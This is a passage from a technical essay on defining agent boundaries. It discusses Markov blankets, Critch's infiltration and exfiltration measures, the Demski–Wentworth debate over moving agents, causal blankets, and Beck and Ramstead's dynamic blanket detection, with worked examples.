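A wider boundary might separate a spot from its surroundings even if the outline does not, but it is easy to design a test of this that is too easy to pass. In one analysis, Pearson conditioned on the flux and the average of u in seven rings around the spot, and the dependence almost vanished. But the rings lay inside the region he was using as the exterior, so fixing them came close to fixing the exterior itself.

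He therefore placed a band around each spot, summarised it by three averages of u and three of v, and measured the dependence between the interior and a ring beyond the band. As a control, he did the same for disks of equal size placed where there was no spot. The results, in nats, were:

| Width of band, in grid points | 0 (flux only) | 8 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
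| Empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

The first value for spots is higher than 0.130 because this analysis computed the exterior slightly differently. The small negative values are estimation error.

A band 24 points wide, a little more than one spot radius, removes the dependence. A band around an empty disk needs to be only 16 points wide. Because influence is short-range, any patch of the surface has a blanket of this kind, so having one does not distinguish a spot from the space between spots. Pearson attributes only the extra 8 points to the spots.

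The band is also an odd boundary for an individual. It covers about three and a half times the area of the spot inside it. The grid holds about 190 spots at a time, and the total area of the spots and their bands is larger than the grid, so neighbouring bands must overlap. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) proposes replacing the yes-or-no blanket with a number between 0 and 1 at each point in space, which measures the degree to which a local blanket makes inside and outside independent. This graded measure suits Pearson's spots better than the idea of a membrane does.

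Although the thin boundary failed, Pearson could still calculate a free energy for the spots. Over 689 divisions, it rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards, as he had originally expected. A much cruder quantity, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, followed almost the same curve. A free energy that behaves as expected is therefore poor evidence that a system has a blanket, let alone that it makes inferences.

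Nobody seems to have published a reply to Pearson yet. He accepts that locally coupled systems may still have blankets of finite thickness. He studied only one setting of the feed and decay rates, and his equations contain no noise, although Friston's theory assumes some. His spots also have no membrane, so a living cell might have a better blanket. *Oscillatory dynamics as the coordination layer of the organism* assumes that a cell's membrane provides its blanket, but names near-zero conditional mutual information as the test of a valid one. That test is still necessary, because the interior and exterior of the six-spin system had no direct contact but were still statistically dependent given the boundary.

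All three simulations tested for a blanket at a single moment. Pearson suggests that a blanket may be more naturally defined over a system's history, and the lamp example supports him. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) defines the blanket over whole paths through time instead of steady-state distributions. Evidence against thin steady-state blankets does not count against a boundary defined over paths.

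## Boundaries defined by influence over time

Someone lying in bed with her eyes shut may remember where she parked her car. Her brain then holds information about the outside world that her skin, eyes and muscles do not hold at that moment, so the surface of her body is not a steady-state blanket. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, credit Nathaniel Virgo with first noticing this problem. The information still came through her senses, since she saw the car when she parked it.

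A definition based on influence from one moment to the next can allow for memories. Critch (2022) proposed such a definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, with AI safety in mind.

### Four parts of the world

Critch defines a living system by four conditions. It is part of the world, its boundary approximately separates its interior from everything else, and the boundary divides into an active and a passive part. (The fourth condition, that the system makes decisions that keep all four true, concerns which bounded things are alive.)

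Critch models the world as a Markov chain. The state W at each time step includes every detail of the world, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. The rule and a starting distribution together determine a probability distribution φ over complete histories of the world.

He then splits W into four variables:

- V, the interior, which he calls the viscera
- A, the active boundary, which the interior mainly controls, such as muscles
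- P, the passive boundary, which the exterior mainly controls, such as retinas
- E, the exterior

The four values together determine W, and nothing counts twice. The four parts need not be separate regions of space.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

No real boundary is perfect, so Critch measures how much influence gets past it. With a prime marking the value at the next time step, his two measures are

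Infil = Aggₜ I( (V′, A′) ; E | V, A, P )

Exfil = Aggₜ I( (P′, E′) ; V | A, P, E )

Agg stands for some way of combining the values from all time steps, such as the average or the maximum.

Suppose an observer knows the present state of a person's interior, muscles and senses, and wants to predict what her interior and muscles will do next. Infiltration is the amount by which also knowing the exterior would improve the prediction. The formula holds V and A fixed because a system's present state helps to predict its next one. It holds P fixed because the exterior is allowed to influence her through her senses. P′ is missing from the left-hand side because the exterior is allowed to change what she perceives.

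Exfiltration measures influence in the opposite direction, from inside the boundary to outside. A person's thoughts may affect the world through her speech and movements, which the formula holds fixed. If a scanner reads her thoughts directly, the scanner's next state depends on V even when A, P and E are known, so exfiltration is positive.

For example, suppose a transmitter outside someone's head holds a new random bit at each step. With probability 10%, it writes this bit directly into a one-bit memory inside the head. Otherwise, the memory takes an independent random value. The memory then matches the transmitter's previous bit 55% of the time, and infiltration is about 0.007 bits per step. If the transmitter always succeeds, infiltration is one bit per step.

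Infiltration is closely related to transfer entropy, a standard measure of how much one process helps to predict another:

TE(X → Y) = I( past of X ; next Y | past of Y )

If X is the exterior and Y is the interior and active boundary, Critch's definition differs in two ways. It also holds P fixed, because otherwise everything a person sees would count as infiltration, and it conditions on the present instead of the whole past. Holding the past of V, A and P fixed as well could only lower the figure.

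### One-step separation

When infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, the system has one-step separation. The next state of the interior and active boundary depends on the present interior and boundary but not directly on the present exterior. Likewise, the next state of the exterior and passive boundary does not depend directly on the present interior.

The flickering lamp has one-step separation, although it is not a steady-state blanket. Anyone who knows its present brightness can predict what the first person will write down next, except for that person's own error, and the second person's notebook does not help predict that error. Infiltration is therefore zero, and by the same argument so is exfiltration. Both are zero whether the lamp counts as active or passive, because neither person influences it.

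In a world that moves in discrete time steps, sparse coupling leads to one-step separation. Rosas and colleagues write out Friston's partition with time steps and independent noise, and the direct influences in that version are the ones Critch's definition allows. A statistical separation therefore follows from which parts directly influence which, although it did not for steady-state blankets.

### From single steps to whole histories

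One-step separation might seem a weak condition, since influence could perhaps build up over many steps. Under two further assumptions, it cannot. The first is that, once the present state of the world is known, chance acts separately on the two sides:

p(v′, a′, p′, e′ | v, a, p, e) = p(v′, a′ | v, a, p) · p(p′, e′ | a, p, e)

The other assumption is that the interior and the exterior start out independent given the boundary:

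p(v₀, e₀ | a₀, p₀) = p(v₀ | a₀, p₀) · p(e₀ | a₀, p₀)

Because the world is a Markov chain, the probability of a complete history is the probability of the starting state times the probability of each transition. Sorting the factors by side gives

p(history) = p(a₀, p₀)
· [ p(v₀ | a₀, p₀) · Πₜ p(vₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ | vₜ, aₜ, pₜ) ]
· [ p(e₀ | a₀, p₀) · Πₜ p(pₜ₊₁, eₜ₊₁ | aₜ, pₜ, eₜ) ]

where Π multiplies over all time steps. The exterior does not appear in the upper bracket, and the interior does not appear in the lower one. Once the full history of the boundary is known, the probability is a product of a factor for the interior's history and a factor for the exterior's. The two histories are therefore conditionally independent. This is whole-path separation, and the last step is the same one that worked for the energy of a system at equilibrium.

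Defining the boundary by its history allows for the memory of the woman in bed. Her interior and the car share information, but the history of her boundary includes the moment when light from the car park reached her eyes. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue more generally in *Embracing sensorimotor history* that there is rarely a reason to expect the interior and exterior to be independent given the present sensory and motor states, whereas independence given the history of those states needs only mild assumptions.

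The argument extends to boundaries that leak. Let leak(T) be the information that the interior's history and the exterior's history share up to step T, given the boundary's history. Then

leak(T) ≤ leak(0) + Σₜ ( infilₜ + exfilₜ + sharedₜ )

where the sum runs over the steps before T, infilₜ and exfilₜ are Critch's quantities for a single step, and

sharedₜ = I( (V′, A′) ; (P′, E′) | V, A, P, E )

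measures how far the same chance events affect both sides. The inequality holds because these are the only three ways for the two sides to gain shared information in a step. Adding the new state of the boundary to what is known cannot raise the total further, because A′ comes with the new interior and P′ with the new exterior.

If the lamp system starts in its steady state, the two notebooks already share 0.21 bits given the lamp's present brightness. They never share more than that given the lamp's full history, however long the experiment runs. The transmitter leaks a negligible 0.007 bits per step, but the inequality permits a total of about 7 bits after a thousand steps, which may not be negligible.

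The inequality is also useful in practice, because whole-path separation is nearly impossible to test directly. A boundary with only two states has about 10³⁰ possible histories over a hundred steps, and no experiment could sample them all. Infiltration and exfiltration are easier to test because they involve only pairs of successive moments.

### Friston's version for paths

The free energy principle now has a formulation in terms of paths too. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) starts from sparse coupling in continuous time, with independent noise in each of the four groups. It shows that the paths of the interior and exterior are independent given the path of the boundary and the starting state of the whole system. This result does not require a steady state or any restriction on circulation. *Path integrals, particular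 kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) then rebuilds the free energy principle on it.

This version avoids the counterexamples to steady-state blankets, and its arrows match Critch's. But Friston and colleagues state a condition that either holds or fails, and treat it as what makes something a thing at all, whereas Critch measures how nearly the condition holds. He also rejects the idea that organisms minimise free energy or surprise, partly because he thinks many settle for what is good enough.

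*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* notes that, under the path version, two objects whose boundaries follow the same path have the same effect on their environment, whatever goes on inside them. One can therefore sort objects into types by the statistics of their boundary paths alone.

### Why the boundary has two parts

Suppose a stairwell light has one switch upstairs and another downstairs, and is on exactly when one switch is up and the other is down. Let the upstairs switch be the interior, the downstairs switch the exterior and the light the boundary, with people on both floors setting the switches at random. Neither switch affects the other, but anyone who can see the light and the upstairs switch can work out the position of the downstairs one. The light is a collider, and knowing its history makes the otherwise independent histories of the two switches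 completely dependent.

A definition with an undivided boundary could miss this if it tests only whether the exterior affects the next interior state and whether the interior affects the next exterior state, since neither happens here. Critch's measures detect the problem whether the light is assigned to A or to P. If the light belongs to A, the downstairs switch helps to predict A′ and infiltration is one bit per step; if it belongs to P, exfiltration is one bit per step. Both measures can be zero only if no part of the boundary responds directly to both the interior and the exterior.

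This condition rules out the three beads joined by springs, because the outer beads both pull on the middle one. Given the middle bead's present position and a full record of its past movements, the positions of the outer beads have a correlation of about −0.15. The record gives partial information about the outer beads' combined pull, so if one is pulling hard upwards, the other probably is not. The beads therefore have a steady-state blanket without whole-path separation. The lamp has the separation but no such blanket, so neither condition implies the other.

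Mechanical forces always act in both directions, so a physical boundary one layer thick will generally have the same problem as the middle bead. A boundary two layers thick avoids this problem. In a row of four beads, the first can represent the exterior, the middle two the boundary, and the last the interior. The outer boundary bead responds to the exterior and the inner boundary bead, while the inner boundary bead responds to the outer one and the interior. Neither responds directly to both the exterior and the interior, so the row has one-step separation over very short time steps.

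Friston and colleagues use four groups for a similar reason. They say this is the smallest partition that allows one-way influences between the boundary and the two sides without destroying the independence. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) uses only three groups (internal, boundary and external) and gives a simple form of the equations that is supposed to guarantee a blanket over paths if the noise is independent. Independent noise is not enough, because the stairwell light example works without any noise. The equations must also prevent any boundary variable from responding to both sides.

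*Causal blankets* computes the two parts of the boundary from data. It starts with a system in two halves, X and Y, and groups all histories of X that lead to the same predictions about what Y will do next. The active variable is the group that contains X's actual history, and the sensory variable is defined the same way with X and Y swapped. Rosas and colleagues prove that this pair always exists and is essentially unique. If chance acts separately on the two halves, the complete histories of X and Y are independent given the pair's history.

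This method avoids having to decide in advance which parts of an organism are its senses, but someone still has to divide the world into the two halves. Every division has such a pair, so the pair's existence cannot show that the division was sensible.

### The dispute over actions and perceptions

Garrabrant welcomed Critch's definition but objected to parts of it. He had previously thought of the boundary as symmetric between its two sides, and he credits Critch's post with showing him how much the direction of influence matters. But he doubts that a boundary divides cleanly into A and P.

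He proposed defining the active boundary as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the interior, and the passive boundary as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing from the exterior. Together these parts would cover the boundary, but they could overlap. A hand feeling its way along a wall could plausibly belong to both, since its movements are actions and also determine what it feels.

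Critch replied that his definition only requires each side to be the main influence on its part of the boundary. Given a list of fine-grained features, he would use Shapley values to assign each one to whichever side had more control over it, so A and P would cover everything without overlapping. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It averages what each contributor adds over all the orders in which they could have joined.

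Garrabrant accepted that this yields a division but was not convinced that the resulting categories are natural. Some features may be controlled by both sides or by neither. He also explained that by "wrong" he meant only that he would like the model to be slightly different.

The stairwell light example supports Garrabrant on this point. Neither switch alone gives any information about the light, but together they determine it, so the Shapley value gives each side exactly half the credit and the rule doesn't place the light on either side. Even when the rule does assign a feature to one side, the other side may still have some control over it. If the interior mostly controls a feature, for example, any direct effect the exterior has on it counts as infiltration. Critch's measures remain usable in such cases, but a positive value may mean only that the two sides share control of some part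 of the boundary, not that anything has reached the interior.

Garrabrant also objects to models in which an agent persists along a single line of time, and thinks the problem is especially serious for boundaries. In his view, time and boundaries are both mostly about which facts make which other facts irrelevant, so a theory of boundaries needs the right theory of time. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant (2022) admits that this is hard to act on, and says that using a simple notion of time is better than saying nothing. He also suggests that the history of an agent's development might be part of its boundary. Whole-path separation fits this suggestion to the extent that it conditions on everything that has happened at the boundary since the start.

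Critch's post acknowledges that it leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, and says that the concept of a boundary is still useful without them. This does not fully answer the objection, which also concerns agents whose environment contains predictions or copies of them. For example, two unconnected computers might run the same program from the same starting state. Infiltration and exfiltration between them are zero at every step, because each computer's next state depends only on its own present state. But someone who is unsure what the program is can learn it from either machine and then predict everything the other will do. The computers' states are dependent from the start, and Critch's measures do not include this initial dependence, leak(0).

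### Long steps and shared events

The measures also depend on the length of a time step. Critch leaves this for later work and doesn't consider it crucial, but it can change the result. Suppose the exterior is a new coin toss at every step. The passive boundary copies the coin one step later, and the interior copies the passive boundary one step after that. Everything reaches the interior through the passive boundary, so infiltration is zero. If an observer looks only at every second step, however, the interior's next recorded state is a copy of the exterior's present one, which the boundary does not yet contain. Infiltration is then one bit, even though everything still passes through the passive boundary. As in the Game of Life, a boundary has to be thick enough that nothing can cross it within a single step.

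In continuous time, an observer can tell the two kinds of infiltration apart by repeatedly shortening the time step. For a linear system with independent noise, the apparent infiltration per second caused by long steps falls roughly with the square of the step length once the steps are short. If the exterior acts directly on the interior, the infiltration per second approaches a positive value instead.

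Long steps can also hide infiltration. Suppose V′ and E′ both copy the same fresh coin toss at every step. Nothing in the present state predicts the coin, so infiltration and exfiltration are zero, yet the interior and exterior always agree and the boundary contains no trace of the coin. A radio mast could produce this pattern by sending a random pulse that sets one bit in a pacemaker and one bit in a nearby receiver to the same value. With shorter steps, an observer would see the pulse in the exterior before it reached the pacemaker and would record one bit of infiltration.

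The shared term in the inequality for leaks equals one bit per step in this case. Rosas and colleagues isolate the same quantity and give two possible explanations for a positive value: the observer may be sampling too rarely, or the two halves may be so tightly integrated that they are poorly described as an agent and its environment. Anyone who reports infiltration and exfiltration should report this third term too.

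### Which histories count

Infiltration and exfiltration are averages over φ, the distribution over histories, so they can only detect influences that vary within it. If φ gives all its probability to a single history, the value of every variable is certain and all mutual information is zero. Both measures are then zero for a person's body and for any arbitrary collection of unrelated parts, so they cannot distinguish between the two.

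Less extreme cases can occur in practice. A gas that seeps through someone's skin at a constant concentration affects her interior without going through her senses, but infiltration is zero because knowing a constant concentration doesn't improve predictions. The measure can also miss an influence that duplicates something already in the boundary. A wire that fed the brain exactly what the eyes were sending would add no infiltration until its signal differed from theirs.

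Errors in the other direction come from incomplete data. Critch's W includes everything, but real observers record only a few variables, and an unrecorded common cause can make the exterior seem to influence the interior. Rosas and colleagues similarly warn that when an observer sees only part of a system, their method shows which variables help to predict others, but not what would happen if someone changed one of them.

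One could detect the influence of the gas or the wire by holding the interior and the boundary fixed, changing the concentration or the signal, and seeing whether the interior's next state changes. *Causal Markov Boundaries* (2021) makes the same distinction between observation and intervention for Pearl's blankets. The smallest set of variables that best predicts a target in ordinary observation can differ from the smallest set that best predicts it after an experimenter has set another variable. Critch says he builds on Pearl's approach to causation, but his formulas use only the observational distribution.

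His framework can support an interventional version because the transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state from every possible present state, including states that never occur under φ. The rule therefore determines whether changing E while holding V, A and P fixed would change the probabilities of the next interior and active boundary. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests looking for boundaries with causal discovery, which infers a causal graph from data.

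A modeller who uses interventions must still choose which ones to consider. If every physically possible exterior counts, nobody has a boundary, because some exteriors include radiation strong enough to pass through the body. If only familiar exteriors count, the gas may go unnoticed again. This choice replaces the choice of φ, and it is an improvement because the modeller can include events that are absent from any record of the past, such as infiltration by a machine that nobody has yet switched on.

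## Agents that move and change their parts

To compute infiltration, one must first specify which variables make up the interior. A list of locations would be enough for a boulder, but a person's boundary has to move with her and persist as the material inside it changes.

### Why a set of places cannot follow an animal

The researcher Sam Eisenstat argued that Markov blankets cannot do this, and Demski published the argument in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023). It runs as follows:

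1. A blanket and the interior it encloses are fixed sets of nodes in a graph of the world, and each node describes one place at one time.
2. An agent's path depends on what it meets along the way.
3. The node for a given place and time therefore contains the agent in some possible histories and not in others.
4. So no fixed set of nodes contains all of the agent, and only the agent, in every history.

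*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* retells Demski's example of a hopping grasshopper. Suppose the grasshopper sits in cell 3 of a long row and, one second later, hops into cell 2 or cell 4 depending on a coin flip. The graph has one node for each cell at each second. A set of nodes that includes both landing cells always contains the grasshopper but also a cell of empty air, while a set that includes only one of them contains the grasshopper half the time. After ten such hops the grasshopper could be in any of eleven cells, so a set that is certain to contain it must also include ten cells of air.

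This large set does have a Markov blanket, made up of the nodes around it, so the argument shows only that a blanket of this kind does not fit the animal. The argument also does not apply to anything that moves predictably. If a tram always keeps to its timetable, one can list in advance which cell it will occupy at each second.

Demski calls it a mathematical error to choose the set after seeing which way the grasshopper hops, because a blanket depends on the probabilities in a model before anyone learns the values of its variables. Once every value is known, all the variables are certain, so any set counts as a blanket.

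Another way to avoid the problem is to give the graph one node for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it is. Some readers defended this choice because physics describes objects and treats position as one of their properties. Demski answers that such a graph already contains a node effectively labeled "you", so we don't need a blanket to find the agent.

### Variables that travel with the agent

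The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that the first premise is too narrow. A blanket made of fixed nodes, which he calls structural, is only one kind. In general, any random variable can serve as a blanket if two groups of variables are independent given it, and it may be any function of the state of the world. "The temperature of the grasshopper's skin" is one such function. It is the temperature of cell 2 in some histories and of cell 4 in others, but it has a definite value in all of them.

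In the row of cells, suppose cells 2 and 4 are each warm or cold, independently and with equal chance. The grasshopper's skin takes on the temperature of the cell where it lands, and a nerve inside then copies the skin. Knowing the temperatures of both fixed cells does not separate the nerve from the outside world, because half the time the cells differ and the nerve then reveals which one the grasshopper is in. On average, the nerve and the position still share half a bit of information. Knowing the skin temperature, a single variable derived from the position and the cells, does separate them, because neither the position nor the cells then add any information about the nerve.

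Wentworth then raised a difficulty with his own reply, suggesting that if we knew which functions made up the blanket, we would presumably already know where the agent was. Demski disagreed, because knowing that skin temperature belongs to a blanket does not tell us where the skin is. The example supports Demski, since a warm skin is equally likely in cell 2 and in cell 4. But part of Wentworth's worry remains, because writing down the function "temperature of the cell that has the grasshopper in it" requires a rule for recognising a grasshopper in every possible arrangement of the row.

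Critch's definition already allows derived variables, because his V, A, P and E are functions of the whole world state. Suppose the grasshopper's nerve controls its legs, so that it hops left after warmth and right after cold. Let V be the nerve, A the next hop, P the skin temperature, and E the position together with the temperatures everywhere else. The next nerve state depends only on P and the next hop only on V, so infiltration is zero. The next position and skin temperature depend only on A, P and E, so exfiltration is also zero. The grasshopper therefore has one-step separation however far it moves.

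Allowing any function as a derived variable creates two problems. A derived variable that copies everything outside is a blanket for anything, because the inside is independent of the outside given a perfect copy of the outside. Derived variables can also be dependent when the variables they are computed from are independent. For example, suppose two cells are each warm or cold, independently and with equal probability, and let the "animal" be whichever cell is warmer and the "surroundings" whichever is cooler. If the animal is cold, its surroundings must be cold too, so the two derived variables share about 0.12 bits of information.

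Pearson faced this problem with his self-replicating spots. His interior and exterior averages are derived variables because they travel with each spot. His program draws a spot's outline from the same concentrations that it then averages, and he notes that outlines which depend on the state could induce some of the dependence he measured. His second way of finding spots gave a similar result, but it also uses the concentrations, so it does not rule this out.

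To follow the spots through time, Pearson also had to add a convention, not supplied by the chemistry, for when one spot has become two, since a spot can stretch into a peanut shape and then relax. His program counts a division only if the two halves survive for more than 50 time units. The exact threshold probably matters little, because the median lifespan is 555 units for spots that die and 1,265 for spots that divide.

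### Getting cause and effect back

Demski accepted Wentworth's main point. He first marked his post as no longer endorsed, then later replaced the mark with a note explaining that the argument relied on an unnecessary assumption, that the blanket must relate nicely to a causal model. The retraction is partial because he thinks giving up this assumption has a drawback, and he reports that Eisenstat was also only somewhat satisfied.

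In a causal graph, an arrow from the skin to the nerve represents how setting the skin's temperature would affect the nerve. A derived variable has no node in the graph, so it has no arrows. If skin temperature is derived, we can say that it predicts the nerve, but not yet that it is an input to the nerve. Demski's original target was Critch, who wants a boundary with inputs and outputs. The interventional version of Critch's measures has the same problem, because it requires changing E while holding P fixed, and it may be unclear what holding a derived P fixed involves.

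A reader of Demski's post suggested a repair known as causal abstraction. The idea is to have two causal models of the same world, a detailed one and a simpler one whose variables are derived from the first. A map takes each detailed state to a simple state, and each intervention on the simple model has one or more matching interventions on the detailed model. The two models fit together if both of these routes always lead to the same result:

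- intervene on the detailed model, let it run for a step, and then apply the map;
- apply the map, make the matching intervention on the simple model, and then let that run for a step.

Category theorists draw the same condition as a diagram in which two paths agree.

Suppose the first five cells of the row are cold, cold, cold, warm and warm, and the grasshopper is in cell 2. The simple model has one arrow, from skin temperature to nerve. Someone can warm the skin in at least two ways, such as heating cell 2 with a lamp or moving the grasshopper to cell 5. The nerve registers warmth in both cases, as the simple model predicts, so it makes sense to call skin temperature an input.

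Suppose the model also has an arrow from the present skin temperature to the next one, and the grasshopper is about to hop one cell to the left. If someone has heated cell 2, the grasshopper lands in cell 1 and its skin turns cold. If someone has moved it to cell 5, it lands in cell 4 and its skin stays warm. Because warm skin can lead to either result, this larger model is not an abstraction of the row. The modeller can make it one by adding another derived variable, the temperature one cell to the grasshopper's left. Heating cell 2 changes only the skin temperature, while moving the grasshopper changes both variables, and the next skin temperature always equals the present temperature on the left.

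Causal abstraction therefore restores the meaning of input and output, and it can show that a proposed set of derived variables is bad, but it provides no way to find one. A modeller who does not know what a grasshopper is would still need some way to arrive at "skin temperature".

### Boundary variables from two histories

The causal blankets of Rosas and colleagues keep only the part of each side's past that helps to predict the other side's next step.

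Let X be a thermostat and Y the room it heats. An observer takes two possible pasts of the thermostat, x and x*, and asks whether the difference between them matters to the room. The two pasts belong to the same group exactly when

p(next Y | x, y) = p(next Y | x*, y)

for every possible past y of the room and every possible next state. The thermostat may have a backlight, a counter of hours in use and a switch for the heater, but only the switch changes what the room will do. All its pasts therefore fall into two groups, and the active variable records whether the switch is on.

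The observer then swaps the roles and groups the room's pasts by their effect on the thermostat. If the thermostat responds only to whether the room is below 19 degrees, these pasts also fall into two groups, and the sensory variable records whether the room is below that temperature. The whole boundary consists of two yes-or-no variables and does not include the thermostat's casing.

These variables can describe past states. Suppose the hot water takes one extra time step to reach the radiators, and nobody records what is in the pipes. The room's next temperature then depends on the switch's previous setting, so that setting is the active variable. A method that looked for the boundary only among the thermostat's present states would miss this variable.

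The compression loses no information needed to predict the next step, since the active variable carries all of the transfer entropy from X to Y. The method does not require a steady state, so it can handle systems whose statistics change over time. The grouping generalises an earlier construction by Martin Biehl and Daniel Polani for worlds in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. In practice, the observer must estimate from finite data whether two pasts lead to the same predictions, and it is hard to confirm that they do.

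The user still has to supply the two halves as separate records, so the method works only if the agent has already been identified. To record a grasshopper, for example, someone would have to follow it as it moved, which requires already being able to tell it from the grass.

Rosas and colleagues treat a large shared term as a possible sign of a poor division. To choose between divisions, one could in principle try many and keep those with a small shared term.

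This test can reject bad divisions, but in some worlds it accepts every division. In Conway's Game of Life, the present grid fixes the next state of every cell, so there are no chance events for two halves to share. The shared term is therefore zero for every way of dividing the grid, including a division into odd-numbered and even-numbered columns. It is also zero if each cell has independent noise.

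### The size of the search

A method that does not start from a given agent has to choose among an enormous number of possible boundaries. If the world has n parts and each is labeled interior, boundary or exterior, there are 3ⁿ possible labelings. That is 243 for five parts, about 3.5 billion for twenty and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for a hundred.

Those figures are for labels that never change. If the labels can change at every step, T steps allow 3ⁿᵀ labelings. Derived variables increase the number further. Five parts with two states each have 32 possible arrangements, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, yes-or-no functions of their combined state. Even the search for blankets with fixed members is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

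Another difficulty, besides size, is that most of the labelings that pass the test will not correspond to anything a person would call an object, because every part has a blanket at every moment in a world of local influences. Choosing among the labelings that pass requires a further principle.

### Labels that change over time

Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead propose simplicity as this principle in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. Their algorithm searches for the labels that allow the most compact description of the whole system's behavior.

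The data are measurements of many small elements, such as the points along a fuse. Each element has a label at each moment, which says whether it is currently part of the interior, the boundary or the exterior. Three summary variables, z, b and s, describe what the interior, boundary and exterior are doing as a whole. An element's measurements depend only on the summary variable that goes with its current label, and the summary variables follow fixed rules:

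| Next value of | May depend on the present values of |
|---|---|
| z (interior) | z, b |
| b (boundary) | z, b, s |
| s (exterior) | b, s |

A similar rule applies to the labels. An element's label can change between exterior and boundary, or between boundary and interior, but not directly between exterior and interior. These changes allow the model to represent eating and breathing. An object can replace all its elements and remain the same object if each one passes through the boundary on its way in or out.

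The algorithm alternates between using its current estimate of the labels to infer the likely course of the summary variables and using that course to revise the labels. It also adjusts the rules of motion to improve a score that rises with fit to the data and falls with complexity. Because different runs can settle on different answers, Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each system and kept the result with the best score.

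The first of four simulated systems used to test the new algorithm was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in from one end knocks a ball out at the other. An older method, which works from the forces between the balls and assumes fixed membership, always finds a single object centred on the middle ball, however the balls are moving. The new algorithm usually labels the swinging balls as the interior, whichever side they are on, and the hanging balls as the exterior. Balls belong to the boundary only during the brief moment of collision, so the boundary is empty most of the time. The second most common labelling makes the hanging balls the boundary, the ball swinging on one side the interior, and the ball swinging on the other side the exterior.

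The second system was a flame travelling along a fuse. Friston had ruled out blankets for candle flames, which makes this a good test for labels that move. Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames and recorded fuel, oxygen supply and temperature at 200 points along the fuse and 800 moments. The best-scoring solution labels the burning zone as the interior, its front and back edges as the boundary, and both the burnt and the unburnt fuse as the exterior. In one run the flame goes out partway through, and the interior and boundary labels disappear with it. Some lower-scoring runs produced odder solutions, including one that labels the burnt fuse behind the flame as the interior.

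The third system, the Lorenz equations, has only one element, a point moving through space. The algorithm labels the point as interior while it circles one of the two regions it keeps returning to, as exterior while it circles the other, and as boundary while it crosses between them. The labels therefore distinguish phases of the point's motion rather than separating an object from its surroundings.

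The last system came from Particle Lenia, an artificial-life simulation in which particles attract and repel one another depending on how far apart they are. Particles that start in random positions gather into something like a cell, with a nucleus, a membrane and later rotating arms. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to eleven objects, and the algorithm used five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. The algorithm gives the membrane a new label when the arms form, so the objects it finds are closer to stages of development than to individuals. Following one organism from birth to death would require joining these stages afterwards.

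The fuse is the most convincing of these results. The algorithm followed the flame along a stationary fuse with no advance information about where the flame was or which bits of fuse belonged to it. The evidence for the method in general is weaker. Beck and Ramstead judge success largely by whether the labels match human intuition. They also warn against relying on the fitted models for prediction, because the models treat every nonlinear effect as noise and lose track of the labels when no new data arrive. In their general theory, the boundary influences how labels change, but in the version they ran it does not.

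Two of their mathematical claims also need correcting. The first is that the rules in the table make the histories of the interior and exterior independent given the history of the boundary. The three beads joined by springs obey the same rules but lack this independence, so the model guarantees only sparse coupling. The second is that the intersection of any two blankets is itself a blanket. Demski answered a similar claim with a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, but a chain of five variables is enough to refute it. The second variable's blanket consists of the first and third variables, and the third variable's blanket consists of the second and fourth. The intersection of these blankets is empty, and an empty set cannot separate variables in a connected chain. The algorithm does not depend on this second claim.

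### What the user has to supply

Unlike the causal blanket method, dynamic blanket detection can be used without knowing where the agent is. It does require a list of elements, a choice of what to measure about each one, and a maximum number of objects. It also cannot identify which side of a boundary is the agent. The rules in the table stay the same if interior and exterior are swapped, and in the second solution for Newton's cradle the two swinging balls have interchangeable roles. In the fuse simulation, the exterior's summary variable tracked the flame's position best, while the interior's tracked the heat.

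Beck and Ramstead claim only that good labels help with prediction and compression, not that the labels have metaphysical significance. In the terms of Bruineberg and colleagues, this makes the boundary a tool of inference and not yet a physical boundary. The position is defensible, but it means that the boundary may change depending on what one wants to predict.

Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, define entities as patterns that extend through both space and time. "In cell 3, then in cell 2" and "in cell 3, then in cell 4" can therefore be two different patterns, so nobody has to find one set of cells that covers both. Their definitions of action and perception apply once someone has chosen which patterns count as entities. They describe that choice as largely independent of the rest and mention several criteria that could guide it.

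The philosopher Andy Clark expects the choice of boundary to remain open for living things. His *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* responds to Jakob Hohwy, who places the boundary of the mind at the sensory receptors and, on the output side, mainly in the spinal cord. Clark accepts that organisms have Markov blankets but argues that these are neither unique nor stationary, and that which one a theorist emphasises depends on what the theorist wants to explain. Newton's cradle is a simple example, since its two common solutions are both reasonable descriptions of the same five balls.

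One can also build the purpose into the algorithm. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, adds a list of requirements to Beck and Ramstead's score, with product design in mind. Each requirement sets a target τ for some property φ of the boundary, such as how hot the outside of a cup should get, along with a tolerance ε and a weight w. A candidate boundary then pays a penalty of

w · max(0, |φ − τ| − ε)

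which is zero as long as the property stays within the tolerance. When the data fit several boundaries equally well, the requirements decide between them, and a gradual change in the requirements can cause a sudden switch from one kind of boundary to another. If the data carry no information at all, the requirements alone determine the answer. For a cup, they come from the designer. To use the method on an animal, someone would have to write down what the animal's boundary is for, and two people with different lists could get different boundaries from the same data.

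## Dividing possibilities instead of space

Most of the methods described so far sort elements, such as grid cells, particles or points along a fuse, into groups. Garrabrant instead divides up all the ways the world could be. The resulting boundary separates what is up to the agent from what is not, and it need not follow any surface.

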